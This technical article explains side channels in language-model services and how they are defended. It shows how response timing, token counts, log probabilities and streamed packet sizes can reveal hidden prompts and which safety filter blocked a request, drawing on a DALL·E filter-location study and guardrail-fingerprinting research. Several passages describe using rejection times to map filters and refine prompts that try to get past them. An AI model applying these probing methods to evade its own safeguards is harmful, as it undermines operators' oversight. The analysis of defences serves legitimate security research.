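# Side channels in language-model services: what timing, token probabilities and traffic reveal about hidden prompts and filter decisions

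## What an outsider can observe in a language-model service

A language-model service takes text from a customer over the internet, runs a large language model on it and sends text back. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Companies also build their own products on models they rent through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. These services hold text that their customers should not read, including the operator's instructions to the model, the safety filters' rules and other customers' conversations. Encryption and access controls protect that text reasonably well.

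Outsiders can often observe how a language-model service behaves while it handles text. The time a reply takes, the size of its packets and the point where it breaks off can all depend on what the service is hiding. Security researchers use the term side channel for an unintended observable of a system, such as response time or packet size, that depends on information the system's designers mean to keep secret. An error message that announces a rejection is ordinary output, but if the rejection comes back two seconds early because a different component issued it, the timing may reveal something nobody meant to disclose. If outsiders can also ask questions of their own choosing, the system may serve as an oracle, meaning that its answers, even a bare yes or no, let them test guesses about a secret.

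### One request from start to finish

When a customer types a question into a chatbot, it usually goes through an input filter before it reaches the model. Input filters are one kind of guardrail, a component separate from the main model that checks prompts or outputs and can block them. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, sorts them by whether they act before, during or after the main model's work. An output filter, for example, checks what the model has generated. A block occurs when a guardrail rejects a prompt or output, whereas a refusal is the main model's own reply that it will not help. The two can look identical to the user because a guardrail typically substitutes a stock apology for the reply.

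AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* documents one commercial version, used on Amazon's platform for renting models. The service checks the prompt against the configured policies in parallel. If it detects a violation, it returns a message the operator wrote in advance and discards the model's inference. Microsoft describes a similar arrangement for its Azure OpenAI Service, which runs a set of classifiers on both the prompt and the completion.

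Blocking a bad prompt before the model answers it saves computation, which Wang and colleagues list as an advantage of early filters. The rejection also tends to arrive sooner than an answer would, so an outsider can use the total time of the exchange to guess which component ended it. On Bedrock, the bill also shows which component it was, because AWS charges only for the guardrail's check when the guardrail blocks the prompt, but also charges for the model's work when it blocks the reply.

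Some designs leave a less clear timing gap. Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, offers a mode in which the filter runs alongside the model and the service holds back the reply until the check has finished. The filter then delays a permitted reply only if it is slower than the model, so a fast filter may be undetectable from the timing of permitted replies.

Once the prompt has passed, the service joins it to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. A hidden prompt is text in the model's context that the observer is not supposed to see. For a user, this can be the system prompt or another user's prompt. The model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's interfaces, shows a usage report attached to the reply, with counts of the tokens in the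 prompt, in the answer, taken from a cache and used for reasoning. A developer who wrote the system prompt learns nothing new from the prompt count, but if the app passed the count along, an end user could subtract the tokens in their own question to get the approximate length of the instructions.

Next the model processes the whole prompt and produces its first token. The time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. It includes network delay, any time spent in a queue, the input filter and the processing of the prompt. Longer prompts generally take longer, unless the service can use a prompt cache. This cache stores intermediate results (the KV cache) for the beginning of a prompt, and the service reuses them when a later prompt begins the same way.

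After that the model writes one token at a time, so the total time grows with the length of the answer. The pace can also vary, notably under speculative decoding, which speeds up writing by using a method that needs less compute to guess several tokens, which the main model then checks together. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Some interfaces return these probabilities as logarithms, usually called "logprobs". OpenAI lets a customer ask for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though support differs between models. This list reveals more than the text alone because it also shows how likely the alternatives to each chosen token were. Those probabilities depend on everything in the context, including the part the reader cannot see.

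The phrase "token-level attack" causes some confusion at this point, because people use it for two unrelated things. It can mean leakage, where an outsider learns something from the lengths, the number or the probabilities of tokens. It can also mean a crafted input, a string of tokens that somebody has chosen so that a classifier will misjudge it. Only leakage is a side channel; a crafted input attacks the filter's judgement and need not reveal anything. (To make matters worse, Wang and colleagues use "token-level" for a guardrail that examines individual words or parts of words instead of whole prompts, which is neither.)

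Most chat services stream their answers, sending each piece while the model is still generating the rest. An output filter that waits for the full answer defeats the purpose of streaming, but one that doesn't wait may let something through. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two compromises. In the default, synchronous mode, the guardrail holds back one or more chunks of text until it has scanned them, which adds a delay. In asynchronous mode, the service sends chunks immediately while the guardrail scans them, and blocks later text if the scan finds a problem. The user may therefore have read part of the offending answer before the stream stops. The stopping point is some evidence of what triggered the filter, though only rough evidence because the scan lags behind the text. The timing of the stream can also reflect the filter's settings when nothing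 is blocked. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), which covers Bedrock's software agents, gives a default of one check per 50 characters and notes that a longer interval produces larger chunks.

Services usually tell the developer why a stream ended. In OpenAI's *Chat Completions streaming events* a natural ending carries the label "stop", while "content_filter" means that the company's filters caused the service to omit content. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three outcomes:

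- If a classifier intervenes during streaming, the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal", the status code is still the 200 of a successful request, and the response can name a policy category such as "cyber".
- If the input fails validation, the customer gets a 400 error.
- If the model declines of its own accord, its words arrive as normal text.

Anthropic calls all of these refusals, although a classifier's intervention is a block in the sense given above. None of the labels is a side channel, because the company publishes them on purpose. But the labels go to the developer, whose app may show users the same apology in every case, and timing can then be the best clue those users have left.

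The last stage is transmission over the network, where TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, hides a packet's contents but not its timing or, to a close approximation, its length. If a service sends each token as it comes, the packet sizes therefore follow the token lengths. By default, OpenAI adds random characters to streamed events to even out their sizes, which it describes in its documentation "as a mitigation to certain side-channel attacks". Developers who trust their network can turn the padding off to save bandwidth.

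### Four observers

Whether any of this amounts to a leak depends on who can observe it. Security engineers specify this in a threat model, which lists the attackers and attacks a system is meant to withstand and those it leaves out. For language-model services, four observer positions matter.

The sender can observe far more than any other outsider. An API customer receives the text, the status code, the stop label, the token counts and, where the model supports them, the token probabilities, and can time the arrival of every chunk. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, responses also commonly include a header, openai-processing-ms, that gives the time the company's servers took to process the request, so the customer does not have to separate server time from network time. Most importantly, the sender chooses the prompt and can send it again, either unchanged or with one word changed. The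 sender cannot see how the filter works internally, any text the filter suppressed before sending or, if someone else built the app, the system prompt. An end user of such an app normally gets only the text and its timing.

Another customer of the same interface sees none of that traffic, only the replies to their own requests. But the two customers may be co-tenants, meaning that their requests or programs share the same server or cache. If one customer's request changes the state of a shared cache, it can change how long the other's request takes.

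Someone watching the network, such as an internet provider or the operator of a Wi-Fi hotspot, sees the addresses at both ends and the size, direction and timing of each encrypted packet. The watcher cannot read status codes, stop labels or token probabilities, because they are encrypted. The watcher also cannot choose the prompts, and can only observe the traffic produced by those the victim sends.

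The fourth position is that of a program running on the same machine as the model. If the operating system isolates programs correctly, this program cannot read the model's memory, but it can time its own memory accesses. When the model's activity pushes the program's data out of a shared processor cache, the program's next access to that data takes longer. Over time, the pattern of slow accesses tracks what the model is doing. Getting onto the same machine is usually the hard part, since cloud customers can rarely choose which physical machine runs their program. It is easier when the model runs on a personal computer alongside other software.

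Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, divide the known side-channel attacks on chatbots into those that use generation speed, shared prompt caches, and the length and timing of packets. Their list omits attacks by a program on the same machine. They also warn that an attacker can often extract private information passively, without either party noticing. This is true of someone on the network, who only listens. It fits cache attacks less well, because a co-tenant has to send requests to measure anything, and a provider can count and limit those requests.

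### The precedent in TLS

The closest precedent for a leaking filter comes from TLS itself. In an older mode called CBC, TLS encrypted data in fixed-size blocks and filled up the last block with padding. The receiving server decrypted the message, checked that the padding had the right form, and then checked an authentication code to make sure that nobody had altered the message on the way. In 2002 the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay showed that an outsider who can tell which check failed can recover the text without the key, given enough altered messages. The outsider intercepts an encrypted message, alters it slightly, sends it to the server and learns whether the padding was valid. Each answer gives only one bit, which rules out some possibilities for a byte of the original message. A server that leaks this bit is called a padding oracle.

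Implementers responded by having the server return the same error for both failures and compute the authentication code even when it already knew that the padding was bad, so that both failures would take about equally long. This was accepted as a fix for some years, but it left a small difference in timing. A server that finds invalid padding doesn't know where the message ends, so it has to assume a length for the computation, and messages of different lengths can take slightly different amounts of work to authenticate. In February 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenny Paterson of Royal Holloway, University of London, announced an attack that exploited this difference and worked against the widely used OpenSSL and GnuTLS libraries. They called it Lucky Thirteen, after the thirteen bytes of header data that enter the computation. They said that they did not think it endangered ordinary users in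 that form, but that attacks tend to improve. Paterson and Martin Albrecht later demonstrated a variant against s2n, Amazon's implementation of TLS, which already included countermeasures against timing attacks.

Like that server, a guardrail runs a check and may hide the result behind a uniform message, but the time it takes can still disclose the result. A padding check, however, follows an exact rule and always gives the same verdict on the same bytes, whereas a filter is often a statistical classifier whose verdict shows only which side of a line a text fell on. Vaudenay's outsider wanted to read somebody else's message, while the sender of a prompt already knows the prompt and could learn how the filter works or which component stopped them. The time differences can also be far larger with a filter. Lucky Thirteen relied on a tiny amount of extra computation, but a filter that blocks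 a prompt before generation may skip seconds of work.

The delay that researchers report for a guardrail does not show how much its timing leaks. Wang and colleagues define a guardrail's extra delay as the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it. That is a sensible measure of how much the guardrail slows responses for users, but a leak depends on the difference between permitted and blocked requests, which an average over all requests can hide. If quick blocks offset slow approvals, a guardrail could add no delay on average and still reveal every verdict through its response times.

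### What noise does and does not prevent

Servers get busy and networks get congested, so response times for the same prompt can differ by a fifth of a second. An outsider can still detect a systematic difference of a few dozen milliseconds by repeating the measurement enough times, because the random fluctuations average out.

Statistics gives the price. Suppose an outsider wants to know whether two kinds of request, for instance blocked and permitted ones, differ in their average response time. Let $d$ be the true difference and $s$ the spread (standard deviation) of individual measurements, the same for both kinds. The average of $n$ measurements has a spread of $s/\sqrt{n}$, and the difference between two such averages has a spread of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. To detect the difference reliably, $d$ has to exceed that last figure by a factor of $z_1 + z_2$, where $z_1$ reflects how seldom the outsider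 is willing to raise a false alarm and $z_2$ how seldom they are willing to miss a real difference. Solving for $n$ gives the number of requests needed in each group:

$$n = 2(z_1+z_2)^2 (s/d)^2$$

At the customary settings of 5% significance and 80% power, $z_1$ is 1.96 and $z_2$ is 0.84. With a spread of 200 ms and a difference of 50 ms, $n$ is about 251 requests per group, which a script can send in an afternoon. Halving the difference quadruples the number of requests needed, and a difference of 5 ms would take about 25,000 per group. For a difference of 500 ms, the formula gives about 3, which is slightly too low because three measurements are too few to estimate the spread well. A calculation that allows for this gives 4.

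The same formula shows how much random delays help as a defence. If the service adds an independent random pause that also has a spread of 200 ms, the variances add and $n$ only doubles, from 251 to about 502. Adding a fixed pause to every reply has no effect, because it leaves $d$ unchanged. More precise timing helps the outsider a lot. If a header giving the server's own processing time cut the spread from 200 ms to 50 ms, the number of requests needed would fall from 251 to 16.

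Real response times have long tails, so a few very slow replies can distort an average. Server load also drifts over the day, so a careful experimenter alternates the two kinds of request instead of sending each kind in one batch. Someone who tests many guesses also needs a stricter significance threshold, or one in twenty of the wrong guesses will look right. Tightening the threshold to 0.1% raises the number of requests needed from 251 to about 546.

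Not every observer can collect enough measurements to average out the noise. A sender can repeat a request until the account runs out of money or reaches the provider's rate limits. Someone watching the network may see a given conversation only once and must rely on the many packets within it. Noise therefore protects some secrets from some observers for a while. A sturdier defence is to reduce the timing difference $d$ to zero by making every reply take as long as the slowest one, whatever the check decided.

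## Locating DALL·E's safety filters by rejection time

Systems that generate images from text are well suited to timing analysis because producing an image takes many seconds, while checking a sentence can take a fraction of one. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) used that difference to work out where OpenAI had placed the safety filters in its image generators DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. OpenAI had said little about how those filters were designed. For most of the study, the researchers could only send prompts and time the replies, as any customer can. *MasterKey*, a 2024 study of chatbots, had already used response times to infer how commercial services defended themselves. As far as Villa and colleagues know, they were the first to do this for image generators.

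OpenAI announced on 14 November 2025 that it would remove both models from its API, and did so on 12 May 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. It scheduled the official DALL·E tool inside ChatGPT for retirement on 30 August 2026, as Tom's Guide reported in *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*. The measurements below describe the filters as they stood around 2024.

### What a rejection time rules out

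DALL·E 3 handled a request in a fixed order. A language model rewrote the customer's prompt into a longer description, a text encoder turned the description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and an image model produced the picture from those numbers. OpenAI could have put a filter after any of these steps. DALL·E 2 worked similarly but had no rewriting step.

A filter that inspects the output of a stage cannot reject anything until that stage has finished. If the first $k$ stages take $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_k$ seconds, a rejection by a filter placed after stage $k$ arrives at a time

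$$T \ge t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_k$$

Suppose that rewriting the prompt takes 3 seconds and drawing the image takes 8. A rejection after 1 second cannot have come from a filter that checks finished images, because no image existed yet. A rejection after 12 seconds may have come from an image filter, but it may also have come from a text filter if the request spent 11 seconds in a queue. A late rejection therefore only suggests an image filter, though the evidence is stronger if many late rejections arrive just after the time at which successful images usually appear.

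This method assumes that the service runs its checks one after another. If a filter runs alongside the model, as in the Writer mode described earlier, the rejection time may reflect little more than the filter's speed.

Verdicts without timing can show that two systems filter differently, but not where the filters sit. Villa and colleagues sent the same 84 prompts to DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 and got different verdicts on 19, of which DALL·E 3 rejected 11 and DALL·E 2 rejected 8. Some of these differences could be chance, since DALL·E 3 occasionally gave different verdicts on the same prompt. In a more convincing comparison, the researchers gave DALL·E 2 a set of 100 rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 had already turned into images, and it rejected 23. So OpenAI had not simply moved the old filter behind the rewriting step.

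### Two groups of rejections in DALL·E 2

For the first timing experiment, the researchers collected 25 words and names that DALL·E 2 rejected, including the names of political leaders, and made an altered spelling of each. They alternated between each word and its altered version, sending both five times, so that a temporary slowdown at OpenAI would affect both. They took the median response time for every word.

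DALL·E 2 rejected the original words within 0.25 seconds. It took longer than that to reject the altered versions, and those times varied much more. A t-test comparing the two average times gave t(48) = -8.31. If the true averages were equal, a result this extreme would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

That result means the averages were about 2.35 standard deviations apart ($8.31 \times \sqrt{2/25}$). For a difference that large, the sample-size formula from the previous section gives about 3 words per list, or about 5 after a small-sample correction. These figures are rough because the formula assumes equal scatter in both groups, and the altered words scattered more. Still, they fit the scaled-down test that Villa and colleagues published so that others could check their result. That test used five pairs of words and 50 requests. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun it now that the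 models are gone from the API, but the researchers also archived their data, with the harmful prompts redacted.

The experiment found two groups of rejection times, one faster than the other. The researchers infer that a blocklist, a plain list of forbidden words, produced the fast group and that a slower filter produced the other. Repetition can't explain the fast replies, since the researchers repeated the altered words just as often. Their inference is reasonable, but a single filter that stopped as soon as it found an exact match would look the same from outside, and whether to call that one filter or two is partly a matter of taste. The researchers don't claim to know how the slower check worked, but they suggest that it may have tested whether a prompt's numerical representation passed some threshold of similarity to harmful content, which takes more computation than looking up a word.

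### A small late rise in DALL·E 3

The next experiment used the DALL·E 3 API and a much larger set of prompts, which Villa and colleagues took from earlier research on harmful images and translated into 27 languages. They plotted the times of 3,329 requests. Most rejections came within 5 seconds, while a successful image could take more than 15 seconds. Rejections also rose slightly at around 12.5 seconds, just after the most common time for a successful reply.

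The authors infer that an early filter examined text and a late filter examined finished images. The evidence for the early filter is good, because the early rejections came back too soon for an image to exist. The evidence for the late filter is the small rise, for which the paper gives neither a count nor a significance test. The rise comes just after the successful replies, as one would expect from an image filter, but an internal retry after a failed first attempt might produce a similar pattern.

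The fastest rejection also differed, taking 1.07 seconds for DALL·E 3 and 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2. Queues and network delays can only add time, so the fastest reply contains the least noise. Collecting more data can only lower a minimum, and the DALL·E 3 sample was larger (4,001 against 274), so the unequal sample sizes, if anything, understate the gap.

Villa and colleagues suggest that the extra second arose either because DALL·E 3 rewrote the prompt before any filter checked it or because its first filter was slower. They favour the rewriting explanation because DALL·E 3 sometimes rejected a prompt and later accepted the identical prompt, or the reverse. A blocklist applied to the original prompt would give the same result every time, but if a language model rewrote the prompt with some randomness, the filter would receive different text on each attempt. A slow first filter with some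 randomness would also fit these observations.

### Internal messages in the ChatGPT interface

DALL·E 3 was also available through ChatGPT, where the researchers could observe more than the total response time. They recorded the traffic between their own browser and OpenAI and decrypted it with the browser's keys, which users can do with their own connections. While ChatGPT was preparing an image, OpenAI's servers sent the browser the rewritten prompt piece by piece as the language model wrote it, although the page never displayed it. The servers also sent the image generator's messages to the chatbot. When a request failed, one of these messages included the type of failure and the phrase the chatbot should use in its apology.

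This was an ordinary disclosure bug more than a side channel, since the servers sent the internal messages to the browser. It also let the researchers time each stage separately, which made the timing far more precise. They reported it to OpenAI on 19 October 2024, and the company acknowledged the report three days later. They recommend that a service send the browser only what the page needs. They also suggest deleting rewritten prompts from the chatbot's context once the image generator has used them, so that no question can get the chatbot to repeat them.

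To establish a baseline, Villa and colleagues used harmless prompts from a standard image dataset. One clock ran from the first piece of the rewritten prompt to the flag that marked its end, and another ran from there until the image arrived. Over 362 runs with GPT-4o as the rewriting model, rewriting almost always took less than 4.8 seconds and drawing took longer. An algorithm chose that threshold as the one that best told the two sets of durations apart. It misclassified only five of the rewriting times, for an F1 score of 0.99. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect.)

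The 4.8-second mark is not the moment at which rewriting ends and drawing begins. It is useful because an error that comes back sooner has almost certainly come back before the service could have drawn an image. The researchers then used harmful prompts to collect 40 errors, of three types:

- "Content policy" errors clustered on the early side of the threshold.
- "Rate limit" errors, for sending requests too quickly, all came before it.
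- "Dalle issue" errors, in which the internal message described a problem while generating images, all came after it.

The rate-limit errors provide a rough check on the method. A well-designed service would check a customer's quota before generating an image, and these errors did arrive early. From the other two error types, the researchers infer an early text filter and a late image filter. The text filter is the safer inference, because OpenAI's message cited the content policy and probably arrived too early for an image to have been generated. For the "dalle issue" errors, the researchers hypothesize that a filter rejected the finished image and the service disguised the rejection as a malfunction. However, a real malfunction during image generation would also come late and produce the same message. Comparing how often harmless and harmful prompts triggered this error would have helped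 distinguish a filter from a malfunction, but the paper reports no such comparison.

### How far the timings support the diagram

Villa and colleagues use these experiments to draw a diagram with four filter positions. The language model may refuse while rewriting the prompt, a text filter checks the prompt, another filter checks its numerical representation, and the last one checks the image. For DALL·E 3, though, the timings only separate rejections that came before an image could exist from those that came after, so they do not distinguish the three early positions from one another. Villa and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They present the positions as supported by their evidence, but say that the mechanisms they suggest for each filter come partly from earlier research and the limited details OpenAI had published.

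Someone trying to get a forbidden image can use rejection times without having the full diagram of the filters. From the time, they can estimate roughly how many filters a prompt passed before one stopped it, and so whether a change brought them closer, which they couldn't learn from the rejection alone. The paper also describes several ways past the filters, and it was shared with OpenAI before publication.

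### Delays that imitate successful replies

Villa and colleagues dismiss adding a random pause to each rejection as a defence, because an outsider can remove most of the pause by sending the same prompt repeatedly and keeping only the fastest reply. If the pause is equally likely to take any length from 0 to 10 seconds, the shortest of $n$ pauses averages $10/(n+1)$ seconds, which is half a second when the prompt is sent 19 times. The fastest rejection from a filter that acts after the image is drawn will still take longer than the fastest from a filter that acts before.

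The proposed defense is to delay rejections so that they take as long as successful responses. When a filter rejects a prompt, the service draws a time at random from the distribution of its successful response times and withholds the rejection until that much time has passed since the request. Repeating the prompt doesn't help an attacker, because the fastest of many rejections will now take about as long as the fastest of many successes.

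To see whether this was practical, the researchers fitted standard curves to their own measurements of successful replies. A log-normal curve fit DALL·E 2, and gamma curves fit DALL·E 3 both in the API and in ChatGPT. A gamma distribution can arise as the sum of several random waiting times, which is consistent with a system that rewrites the prompt and then draws the image. The largest gap between the measured and fitted cumulative distributions was 0.045 for the DALL·E 3 API and about 0.063 for the other two, and the statistical test gave little or no evidence against any of the fits. Such a test can miss a real mismatch, and its standard form is too lenient when the curve's parameters are estimated from the same data. A company could avoid this problem by sampling directly from its recorded response times.

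The authors conclude that rejections would become statistically indistinguishable from successes. For early rejections that is nearly right, but a late rejection can already have taken longer than the time the service draws. Let $R$ be the time at which the filter is ready to reject and $S$ the time drawn. The customer then receives the rejection at $\max(R, S)$. For an early text filter $R$ is small, so the result is almost always $S$, as intended. An image filter acts only after the picture exists, so $R$ itself has roughly the distribution of a successful reply. In about half of all cases it will exceed $S$. If $F(t)$ is the share of successful replies that arrive by time $t$, the share of late rejections that arrive by then is

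$$P(\max(R,S) \le t) = F(t)^2$$

The median late rejection therefore takes as long as a success at the 71st percentile, because $0.71^2$ is about one half. If the times are roughly bell-shaped, the average late rejection takes 0.56 standard deviations longer than the average success. By the formula from the previous section, detecting that difference takes about 50 requests per group. Applying the same defence to every rejection would therefore reduce the leak but not remove it.

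To fix this, the service should delay only the early rejections and release the late ones at once, since a late rejection has already taken about as long as a success. This works if the image filter takes the same time to reject a picture as to approve one. The delayed rejections also have to match the current distribution of response times for similar requests, because those times change with server load and the kind of image requested. A curve fitted last month to all requests together could make the artificial delays stand out. The archived DALL·E data have the same limitation, and Villa and colleagues warn that average and median times may shift as OpenAI updates its systems.

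Delaying rejections also has drawbacks. If a service rejects 100 prompts a second and holds each rejection for 10 seconds, 1,000 connections are waiting at any moment. They take little computation but use memory and connection slots, and someone could deliberately send forbidden prompts to fill them. A customer whose prompt was rejected by mistake also waits longer to find out. The service still keeps the main benefit of an early filter, because it never has to generate the image.

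### Remembering rejected prompts

Villa and colleagues also suggest a rejection cache, a list of prompts that the service has recently rejected. The service checks this list first and immediately rejects any prompt on it. An outsider who sends the same prompt five times then gets only one measurement of the filter and four of the cache. Entries expire after a while so that a mistaken rejection isn't permanent. The cache also takes little computation and saves the service from running its slower filters again.

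Caching only slows the outsider down, as the paper acknowledges. The cache recognises exact repetitions, so each different prompt still gives one fresh measurement, and the DALL·E 2 experiment compared two lists of 25 prompts. Measuring each prompt only once would have made the times noisier, but the difference between the lists was so large that this may not have mattered much.

A cache shared by all customers could create a new leak. If a prompt is rejected unusually fast the first time a customer sends it, someone else has probably sent it recently. Giving each account its own cache would prevent this but would catch fewer repeated prompts. Applying the same artificial delay to cached rejections as to other early rejections would also prevent it.

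### Filtering only after generation

The timing signal largely disappears if every filter runs after the model has finished. Villa and colleagues make this point about a competition in which 163 teams built and attacked defences meant to stop a language model from revealing a secret. All the filters there examined the model's output, so response times could not help determine whether a filter ran before or after generation.

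That design loses the computation that early filters save, since the service has to generate every forbidden answer in full before discarding it. This may be tolerable for text, but generating images takes a lot of computation. The design also doesn't remove every difference in timing, because output filters that run one after another can still take different amounts of time, especially if one looks up words and the next uses another language model. To hide which filter rejected an answer, the service would have to run them all each time and wait for the slowest.

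### The filter order OpenAI now publishes

OpenAI has replaced DALL·E several times, most recently with GPT-Image-2.6, whose release OpenAI's *Changelog* dates to 4 November 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes language-model checks that can refuse a request before it reaches the image generator, and a monitor that examines the text and any images going into the generator and then the finished picture. Outsiders therefore no longer need to time rejections to learn the general order of the filters, though the card doesn't confirm the diagram for DALL·E 3, which was a different system.

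Customers might still want to time rejections to learn which check stopped a particular prompt. In OpenAI's own test with prompts written to produce forbidden images, the safeguards blocked 21.9% of attempts with GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two new models it tested, and let an unsafe image through in 1.09%. The system card doesn't separate the attempts blocked before image generation from those blocked after it. A customer could estimate the split from rejection times unless the service evens out its response times.

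## Telling a guardrail's block from the model's own refusal

When a chatbot replies "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", the user often can't tell whether the model refused or a guardrail sent a stock apology. Villa and colleagues mostly had to work out which of DALL·E's filters had acted, but in a chatbot the refusal may also come from the main model. Some operators reveal a block by returning an error code or an extra header. Others return the usual success code, 200, with a sentence the model could have written.

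Operators need to know which component refused a prompt because the guardrail and the model fail for different reasons. Suppose an assistant declines 95 of 100 harmful test prompts. If the guardrail stopped them, the operator can replace the model without losing much protection. If the model declined them, the guardrail may not be working at all, and nobody will notice until a more compliant model is installed. An auditor who credits the guardrail with all 95 refusals will miss the fault too. When a customer complains that a harmless question was refused, the operator also has to know whether to adjust the guardrail or the model's instructions. Attackers want to know which component refused because targeting the wrong one wastes queries.

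Automated security tools can also misclassify refusals. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, a 2026 paper, describes tests in which researchers ran a scanner against a language-model application as they added layers of defence. One of the scanner's scores counts how many probes receive an HTTP error, which is all that a network firewall could observe without reading the replies. The score stayed at 0 through the first layer and rose only with the addition of a layer that had a budget or rate limit, because a refusal sent with HTTP code 200 doesn't count as an error. Another part of the scanner misclassified the application's refusal messages as evidence that an attack had worked, and these false alarms made up most of the 37 problems it still reported with every defence in place.

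### Detecting a guardrail with forty prompts

Hackett and Garraghan (2026), in *Behind the Refusal*, tested whether an outsider with ordinary API access and no knowledge of the model or the guardrail could tell blocks from refusals. According to Mindgard's company article about the study, also titled *Behind the Refusal* (2026), the researchers tested 162 configurations, combining nine guardrails, six ways of presenting a block and three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Each run used ten harmless prompts and thirty malicious ones, ten each for prompt injection (smuggling instructions into a model's input), jailbreaks and toxic content.

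The researchers compared replies to harmless and malicious prompts on three kinds of signal. The HTTP signals included status codes, headers and response structure. The wording signals included explicit mentions of blocking and sentences that recurred across replies. The timing signals were total response time and estimated time per token.

Forty prompts are enough to detect a signal that appears every time. Suppose all ten malicious prompts in a set return an error code and none of the ten harmless prompts do. If the type of prompt made no difference, a split that extreme in either direction would have a probability of 2 in 184,756 by Fisher's exact test, which the researchers used for signals of this kind. If only five of the malicious prompts and none of the harmless ones returned the code, the probability would be about 3%, which is weak evidence once someone has checked dozens of signals.

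The combined method detected the guardrail in all 162 configurations and raised no false alarms. HTTP signals alone detected it in 67%, because some ways of presenting a block left no trace in them. A language model judging the reply text detected it in 86%, but also reported a guardrail in 33% of the unprotected controls.

That last result means less if there were few controls. Mindgard doesn't say how many it used, but if it tested one unprotected version of each model, there were three, and 33% would be a single false alarm. With three controls, a method that wrongly reported a guardrail half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of raising no false alarms. The detection rate is based on many more cases, but the 162 combinations reuse the same nine guardrails and three models, so they are not independent.

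After detecting a guardrail, the researchers recorded the signals that accompanied its blocks and used them to classify the replies to 100 new prompts. They separated blocks from the model's own refusals with an average F1 score of 98%, and perfectly for five of the nine guardrails. They also roughly identified the categories of content each guardrail covered, and their results broadly matched the vendors' descriptions. The one mismatch was a classifier that its vendor describes as a prompt injection detector, which responded weakly to jailbreaks, though the two categories overlap.

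The researchers chose malicious prompts that would trigger a guardrail but not the model's own refusal. Everyday prompts don't separate the two as cleanly, so an outsider relying on them would probably do worse. Mindgard also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security testing for AI systems. SecurityBrief, a technology news site, identifies Garraghan as Mindgard's founder and chief science officer and as a professor at Lancaster University. This is no reason to doubt the measurements, but a test by a group with no commercial interest would be welcome.

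### Why a fast reply may mislead

According to Mindgard, HTTP signals and wording were the most reliable signs of a guardrail. Timing was supporting evidence but could produce false alarms, because an unprotected model sometimes gives a shorter, and therefore faster, answer to a malicious prompt.

A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Let $g$ be the time an input filter takes, $f$ the model's time to first token without the filter, $r$ the number of tokens in its reply and $v$ its speed in tokens per second. Ignoring the network, a block and a reply from the model take

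$$T_{\text{block}} = g, \qquad T_{\text{model}} = g + f + r/v$$

If $f$ is 0.4 seconds and $v$ is 50 tokens per second, an unprotected model ($g = 0$) takes 8.4 seconds to give an answer of 400 tokens and 0.8 seconds to give a refusal of 20 tokens. It therefore responds to malicious prompts about ten times as fast as to ordinary ones. Repeating the measurement would confirm this difference without showing whether a guardrail caused it. The outsider has to compare replies of similar length, where a block and a refusal differ by $f + r/v$, or 0.8 seconds here.

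That is still a large difference by the standards of timing attacks, provided the guardrail is fast. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, timed two guardrails on 277 steps taken by an agent, a program in which a model carries out a task by calling tools. Running on GPT-5.5 without a guardrail, the agent took 3.75 seconds per step. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, added 0.15 seconds, or 4%. The researchers' own guardrail took about ten times as long as Llama Guard 3, largely because it wrote an average of 78 tokens to explain its decision, while Llama Guard 3 wrote three.

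*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) converted the prompt into a list of numbers and ran a small classifier on it, without generating any text. At the slow end, *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tested NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that can use a language model for its checks, in front of a model that reads security alerts. These studies used different hardware, so the figures below show only the general range.

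| Guardrail | Time per check | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex-Guard | 0.04 s | Ahmed and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.15 s | Chen and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.26 s | Ahmed and colleagues |
| NeMo Guardrails, blocked prompt | about 0.5 s | Koutidis and colleagues |
| Safety Sentry | 1.57 s | Chen and colleagues |

The NeMo setup produced two separate groups of response times. A blocked prompt needed one model call and returned a canned refusal in about 0.5 seconds. A permitted prompt needed three calls in sequence, to check the prompt, answer it and check the answer, and took about 10 to 15 seconds on a single Apple computer. The difference is large enough to see without statistics. But if the guardrail blocks the answer instead of the prompt, all three calls have already run, so the block takes about as long as a permitted answer.

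Heavy load makes it slightly harder to identify a guardrail's block by its speed. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a paper on a guardrail for software agents, reports that 90% of checks stayed under 100 milliseconds at every load tested, while the slowest 1% exceeded that at 30 requests per second. An outsider would therefore measure some slow blocks at busy times, but most would still be fast.

A guardrail with several tiers could leak how suspicious a prompt looked, as well as whether it was blocked. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, studied a design that blocks prompts with a high harmfulness score, admits those with a low score and checks the model's answer only when the score falls in between. Of 970 prompts, 79 received this extra check. They did not measure latency, but in a live service the check would delay the answer. If a permitted answer arrived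 slightly late, the sender could infer that the prompt had been scored as borderline.

### Where a filtered stream stops

Streaming adds another clue, because an output filter may act after part of the answer is already on the screen. Microsoft has offered the same two options for Azure OpenAI as Amazon does for Bedrock: buffering the text until the filter has checked it, which is the default, or checking it asynchronously. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, the asynchronous filter flagged offending text within roughly 1,000 characters.

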